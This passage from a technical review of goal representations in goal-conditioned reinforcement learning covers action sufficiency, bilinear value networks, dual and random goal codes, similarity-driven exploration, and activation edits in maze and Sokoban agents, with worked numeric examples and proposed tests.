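The failure occurs in embeddings trained on state values, V(s,g). A network that predicts Q(s,a,g) has to output a value for each action, so its embedding cannot represent two goals identically if the actions rank differently for each goal. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if the state, the action and the embedding determine Q exactly, the embedding is action-sufficient. The proof assumes that the optimal policy chooses at random among equally good actions.

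An exact bilinear value network meets this condition because f(s,a) does not depend on the goal, so the state and φ(s,g) are enough to compute the value of every action and choose the action with the highest value.

The length of φ(s,g) does not determine which action is best. On the number line with γ = 0.98, the correct step towards a goal one cell away has a value of −1, and the wrong step has a value of −2.94. Let the action embeddings be (1, 0) for a step right and (0, 1) for a step left. The goal on the right then has the embedding (−1, −2.94), and the goal on the left has (−2.94, −1). The best step is different for each goal, but both embeddings have a length of 3.11. A plot of lengths would correctly put the two goals at the same distance, but it would not show which direction each one is in.

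Hyeon and colleagues also tested Q-trained embeddings in HIQL. On the two-cube task, the success rate was 0.42, the same as with the action-trained embedding. On the three-cube task it was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for the value-trained embedding and 0.41 for the action-trained one. Each figure is an average of only four runs. Both the Q-trained and value-trained embeddings were frozen before the controller learned to use them, so joint training with the controller cannot explain why the Q-trained one did better.

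### Distances from every state

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) offer a competing view of what a goal embedding should contain. They represent a goal by its distances from all states, instead of its distance from the current one. In a corridor with cells 1 to 5, the goal on cell 4 becomes (3, 2, 1, 0, 1) and the goal on cell 2 becomes (1, 0, 1, 2, 3). Both goals are one step from cell 3, so the middle entries match, but the lists differ. They prove that such a list, together with the current state, always contains enough information for an optimal policy. In a deterministic world, this is because the best action leads to a state whose entry is one lower.

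So this result does not contradict the number-line example, since a complete set of distances is enough to choose an action even though a single distance is not.

In practice the list would be too long, so Park, Mann and Levine train a value network of the form ψ(s)·φ(g) and use φ(g) as the goal embedding. Across 13 OGBench tasks, one standard agent succeeded 41% of the time with this embedding and 34% with the raw goal. On the two-cube task, it succeeded 60% of the time with the embedding and 35% with the raw goal. But the embedding lowered success from 47% to 31% when a simulated ant had to dribble a ball, and from 22% and 65% to zero on two image-based puzzles. The researchers traced the puzzle failures to processing the goal image separately from the current image, since the agent also scored zero with raw goals processed that way.

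A value-trained embedding therefore helped on the same family of cube tasks where HIQL's did badly. The obvious difference is that the same φ(g) has to work for every state. The agent also had no planner that needed to predict the embedding. Hyeon and colleagues did not include the dual embedding in their comparison, so it is unclear how it would perform in HIQL. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a HIQL-style agent that still learns its subgoal embedding from state values, but as φ(g). The number-line objection would not apply to this embedding if the agent's values were exact.

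Hyeon and colleagues object that an exact φ(g) keeps too much information. If two different goals had the same embedding, their values would be equal from every state. The first goal's value is 0 at the first goal, so the second goal's value would also be 0 there, and the two goals would have to be identical. An exact φ(g) therefore has to distinguish all goals, including goal images that differ only in irrelevant details such as lighting.

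Park, Mann and Levine prove instead that their representation ignores such details. Both proofs are correct, but they use different definitions of arrival. Hyeon and colleagues assume that the value is 0 only when the state and the goal are identical. Park, Mann and Levine count two images of the same underlying situation as the same goal, so the distance between them is 0 and the embedding can merge them. In real recordings, an agent trained to reach one exact image is closer to Hyeon and colleagues' assumption.

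The form of an embedding can matter as much as its content. Park, Mann and Levine tested exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that light and its neighbours. They described each board by its distances from 64 random boards, which gives exactly the same information as the board itself, yet agents learned faster and solved more puzzles with this description. The value-trained embedding in HIQL could likewise have done badly either because it lost relevant information or because it stored that information in an awkward form. Hyeon and colleagues' robot results do not distinguish between these explanations, because they computed the action gap only for the embeddings in the Discrete Cube, not for the trained ones.

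### Random goal codes in mazes

In some tasks, the distances in a goal embedding appear to make little difference to an agent's success. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, gave agents in simulated mazes the exact distances from up to 256 landmarks to the goal, computed by breadth-first search. In a large ant maze, one agent succeeded 30.0% of the time with the exact distances, 32.2% with the learned embedding of Park, Mann and Levine, and 31.9% with a list of random numbers for each goal cell, unrelated to distance.

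This fits action sufficiency, because a random code still identifies the goal cell. A policy can learn which way to go for each code, just as a person can learn the way to a room from its number. However, the comparison is quite uncertain, as the 95% interval runs from random codes doing about 5 points worse than exact distances to doing about 9 points better.

Adding the same kind of random code to the agent's own position raised success to about 71%. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty in these mazes was telling its own positions apart, not understanding the goal.

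Exact distances did help in a different architecture. When Sakib and colleagues had the value network and the policy read the goal code through attention, which lets a network select the entries relevant to its current state, success rose to 63.2% with exact distances but only to 36.1% with learned ones. The earlier tie between the codes was therefore partly due to how the network combined its inputs. Attention did not help on the two robot-arm tasks they tried, and they limit their conclusion to navigation.

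## Whether the network uses what the geometry shows

In a bilinear value network, the length of φ(s,g) could match the number of steps to the goal exactly and still have no effect on which action has the highest value. To see why, multiply φ(s,g) by a positive number c and leave the action embeddings as they are. The value of each action becomes

f(s,a)·(cφ(s,g)) = c × (f(s,a)·φ(s,g))

Multiplying φ by a positive number c multiplies every action value in a state by c, so the greedy action stays the same. At four steps from the goal in the corridor, tripling φ changes the values of the right and wrong steps from −3.88 and −5.71 to −11.6 and −17.1, and the right step still has the higher value. The greedy action stays the same even if c differs for every state and goal.

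The choice between two actions depends only on the sign of (f₁ − f₂)·φ. Adding to φ a vector perpendicular to all such differences therefore does not change the greedy action. With four actions, the differences span at most three dimensions, so at least 13 of the 16 dimensions of φ do not affect the choice in that state.

### Where the length matters

The length does affect the value estimates. A value of −11.6 converts to about 13 steps instead of 4. A planner that compares states by value, like the one Opryshko and colleagues built, might then avoid a state that is actually close to the goal.

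Training also spreads wrong values to other cells. The training target for the cell before this one is −1 plus 0.98 times this cell's value, so tripling φ lowers that target from −4.80 to −12.4. The greedy action stays the same in the cell where we changed φ, but further training could change it in other cells.

Length also matters if the agent samples actions with probabilities that depend on their values. Under the common softmax rule, which makes these probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the values, actions worth −1 and −2 have probabilities of 73% and 27%. Tripling φ changes them to 95% and 5%.

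The agent in Hong and colleagues' maze experiment is a special case because its actor never receives the goal embedding φ, and the critic is used only to train the actor. Lengthening φ in a state makes the critic's corrections to the actor larger there without changing their direction, so states with a long φ have more influence on the weights that all states share. After training, deleting the critic, along with every vector in the maze plot, would not change the agent's behavior.

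### Freezing f and resetting f

Hong and colleagues tested the separate roles of f and φ on robot tasks by changing one part at a time. In the experiment on adapting to new goals, they switched off hindsight experience replay during the first stage because it could have added the held-out goals to the training data. They expected that only φ would need adjusting in the second stage, since f(s,a) does not take the goal as input, so in one version they froze f.

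This version adapted better than the single network, which suggests that much of what f had learned was useful for the new goals. But its success rate levelled off clearly below that of the version with both parts trained. If f had captured everything about the effects of actions, training it further should have made little difference, so Hong and colleagues concluded that the separation was "not fully learned". Each run started from the best of several pretrained models, so the size of the gap may partly depend on those particular weights.

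They suggest limited data and the arbitrary scale of f and φ as possible reasons. Scale alone can't explain a lasting gap, because φ can still adjust to compensate. Limited data is a more plausible reason, since f may lack distinctions that the first set of goals never required.

For example, suppose an agent on an open grid practises only with goals one cell to its right or left. Let f be (1, 0) for a step right, (0, 1) for a step left and (0.746, 0.746) for a step up. With φ = (−1, −2.94) for the goal on the right and (−2.94, −1) for the goal on the left, all six values are correct. If the goal is instead one cell above the agent, steps right and left should both have a value of −2.94. This forces φ to be (−2.94, −2.94), which gives the step up a value of −4.39 instead of −1. While f is frozen, no φ can make all three values correct. A network with 16 coordinates can fit more values at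 once, but the same problem can occur.

To transfer agents between tasks, Hong and colleagues instead kept φ and reset f to random weights. The tasks were pushing, pick-and-place and sliding, which all aim to move an object to a target but differ in their physics. Resetting f gave a higher final success rate than the alternatives in four of the six transfers, all except the two that started from sliding. They call the gain limited and suspect that φ also depends on the physics. When an object is near its target, for example, φ should favour lifting in pick-and-place and pushing in sliding.

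Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If a door closes far along a corridor, values fall for goals beyond it and stay the same for goals in front of it. Since f is the same for both, φ has to account for the difference. The design can at best separate an action's immediate effect from everything that follows, much of which also depends on the dynamics.

### Similarity to the goal as a reward

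*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose behaviour depends more directly on its embeddings. The agent pursues a single distant goal from the start of training and receives no rewards. Its contrastive critic computes f(s,a)·φ(g), with all embeddings scaled to length 1. The network φ also embeds ordinary states, so φ(s)·φ(g) is the cosine between the embeddings of a state and the goal, here called their similarity.

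The actor looks for actions with a high f(s,a)·φ(g). Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training makes f(s,a) equal to the average embedding of the states that follow, where a state t steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^t. Taking the dot product with φ(g) then gives

f(s,a)·φ(g) = (1 − γ) E[φ(s₀)·φ(g) + γ φ(s₁)·φ(g) + γ² φ(s₂)·φ(g) + …]

The sum in brackets has the form of a discounted total reward, where the reward at each step is similarity to the goal. The actor therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for similarity. The assumption can hold only approximately for vectors of length 1, because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions has length less than 1.

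This implicit reward changes during training. At first all states have similar embeddings, so every state resembles the goal. The component they share does not help the critic tell true futures from random ones, and because the vectors have fixed length, it leaves less of each vector for differences that would help. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, for a simplified case in which the goal has not yet appeared in the data, that training turns the embeddings of visited states until they are at right angles to φ(g). Those states then give less implicit reward, so the agent moves on to others. Once the agent finds the goal, the goal becomes a true future of the states on the way there, and their similarity to it should rise.

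They checked this in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks, storing each state's embedding in a table instead of computing it with a neural network. The states the agent visited most had low similarity to the goal before it reached the goal and high similarity afterwards. When they replaced the embeddings with a table that held a separate similarity number for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. Moving one state's embedding changes its similarity to every other state at once, while changing one of the separate numbers affects only one pair.

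The strongest evidence that similarity drives behaviour comes from three interventions in simulated mazes:

- When they moved the agent's starting point close to the goal, it went to the nearest region of high similarity, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal.
- When they set the embeddings of a patch in one room equal to φ(g), the agent visited that room much more often, and it frequently made a detour through the patch on successful trips to the real goal.
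- When they set the embeddings of a whole room to −φ(g), the agent avoided the room during training and in later tests, and found another way to the goal.

Bastankhah and colleagues describe these effects in words and pictures, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. All of them go in the direction the theory predicts, though, and the third effect is hard to explain if similarity has no influence. The edits to the patch and the room probably work through further training. An action's score is computed from f(s,a) and φ(g) but not the embedding of the patch, so f must first learn that some actions lead to states that now resemble the goal.

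The first intervention also shows that an agent can rely on an embedding that represents distance inaccurately. The geometry can therefore affect behaviour even when it correlates poorly with the number of steps.

### Predicting behaviour after further training

A geometric measure can predict behaviour even if it doesn't come from the network's own vectors. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then trained some of them again with a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

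They describe an object by a vector x with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Their model predicts preferences from a fitted table M that says how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on object x, the model gives object y a value equal to the fraction

(y·Mx)/(x·Mx)

of the value of x. This is like a projection, with M defining lengths and angles. With their fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%. The agent trained on red crosses did strongly prefer crosses to red objects.

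The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of cases, excluding near-ties. Among attempts in which the agent reached one of the two objects, the figure was 79.0%. The rank correlation between predicted values and scores computed from the agents' choices was 0.79. For agents that Brown and Young left out of the fitting, the average KL divergence of the predictions from the observed choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a guess that gives every outcome equal probability.

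A harder test used only agents trained in one stage to predict agents trained in two. The full model's error was 0.185, against 0.378 for the uniform guess. Ignoring the first stage raised the error to 0.264, so early goals still mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.202.

These are good predictions from 57 fitted numbers, but M summarises the agents' choices. Brown and Young did not measure it inside the networks, so its success does not show that any agent computes such a similarity. They also trained only one agent for each training history. A next step would be to use each network's internal vectors after the first stage to compute similarities between objects, then test whether those similarities predict the choices after the second stage as well as M does.

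### Editing agents that play games

Intervening inside a network can show more directly what it uses. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that turns an image of a maze into action probabilities. During its training, a piece of cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

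One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that seemed to mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze and checked the most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

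The effect was small when averaged over all squares. Replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place, compared with about 0.6% for 11 randomly chosen channels. The effect is much larger where the routes divide, which may be because most squares in a maze offer no real choice of route.

Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value at a chosen position. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one number and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. At these probabilities, the agent's chance of walking a 10-step path without a wrong move is 1.3% and 2.6%, respectively, so the control is far from complete.

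Several edits failed:

- Targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner were hard to reach.
- Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also carry its position.
- Subtracting the difference between the layer's activity with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding this difference had no effect.
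- Adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make it less likely.

Mini and colleagues suspect that subtracting the cheese vector mostly hides the cheese from the rest of the network. This could also explain why adding the vector does nothing, because the cheese is already visible. The channels may then represent where the cheese is, rather than how strongly the agent pursues it.

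Sokoban allows a test of plans as well as positions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the puzzle without an explicit model of its rules. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict from which side the agent would next enter it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 parameters and read only the network's activity at that square. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board, so most of the computation needed to predict these moves had happened in the network.

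Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though the plans often had flaws, such as a missing step. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They also saw it switch to a longer route when a short one turned out to be blocked.

A probe can find information that the network barely uses, as in the planning models with high probe scores but uninformative distances. Bush and colleagues therefore also altered the plan representations, and report that this made the agent form and carry out the plans they had chosen. In their slides for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they mention preliminary signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game.

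*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some channels store future moves, and the connections between them match the change in position each move causes, extending a route one square at a time. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. This kind of account explains how later computations use a representation, which neither a probe nor a successful edit can do alone.

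### Interventions for a value model

A value model allows more exact predictions than these game-playing agents do, because the correct values can be calculated from the map. For example, suppose a loop has 12 cells numbered like a clock face, with the agent on cell 4, the goal on cell 12, a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.98. The network receives the positions of all walls as part of the state. Before running the network, the researcher can write down what should happen after each change.

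| Change | Steps to the goal | Steps back | Best first step | Values of the best and the other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | Anticlockwise | −3.88 and −5.71 |
| Goal moves to cell 7 | 3 | 3 | Clockwise | −2.94 and −4.80 |
| Wall between cells 1 and 2 | 8 | 8 | Clockwise | −7.46 and −9.15 |
| Cells 1 and 2 connected only from 1 to 2 | 8 | 4 | Clockwise | −7.46 and −9.15 |
| Wall between cells 8 and 9 | 4 | 4 | Anticlockwise | −3.88 and −5.71 |

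Moving the goal is the easiest test to pass, since even a network that follows straight lines would switch direction. Closing the passage between cells 1 and 2 is harder, because the number of steps doubles while the straight-line distance stays the same. The one-way passage tests whether the network treats the two directions separately. The wall between cells 8 and 9 is a control that should change nothing here, so it would reveal a network that reacts to any new wall.

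If the network receives only coordinates, a new wall can't affect its outputs until it has trained in the changed maze, so the prediction must include how much further training the network gets.

The closed passage can also be used to test the separation between f and φ. The new wall is not next to cell 4, so it doesn't change the immediate effects of the agent's actions there. If f describes only those effects, combining the old f with the new φ should give the new best step, and combining the new f with the old φ should give the old one. Getting both results would be good evidence for the separation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network may use different coordinates for the two layouts. Mixing f and φ from different layouts could then give the wrong step even if f and φ from the same layout work together.

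The last intervention edits φ directly. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for a step right and (0, 1) for a step left, and φ = (−1, −2.94), so that stepping right has the higher value by 1.94. The shortest edit that makes the two values equal points from the right embedding toward the left one. Its length is the gap in value divided by the distance between the embeddings, or 1.94/1.41 = 1.37, and any longer edit in the same direction reverses the choice. An edit of length 1.37 in the direction (1, 1) raises both values by 0.97 and doesn't change the choice. This second edit is a better control than a random one, which in 16 dimensions would usually have only a small component in the direction that affects the choice.

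Editing the critic changes behaviour directly only if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values. The maze agent of Hong and colleagues uses an actor to choose actions, so it would behave as before unless the actor were trained further against the edited critic.

The effect of such an edit on the values in one state follows from arithmetic, so confirming it teaches nothing about the network. It would be informative to test whether a direction has the same meaning in other states. The researcher could average the difference between the φ vectors for two goals over half of the states, add this average to φ for the first goal in the other half, and count how often the greedy action becomes the one for the second goal. In a similar test, the cheese vector of Mini and colleagues worked in a new maze only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Before testing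 the value model, the researcher should choose which states to count, excluding those where the action is the same for both goals, and set the success rate below which the claim fails.
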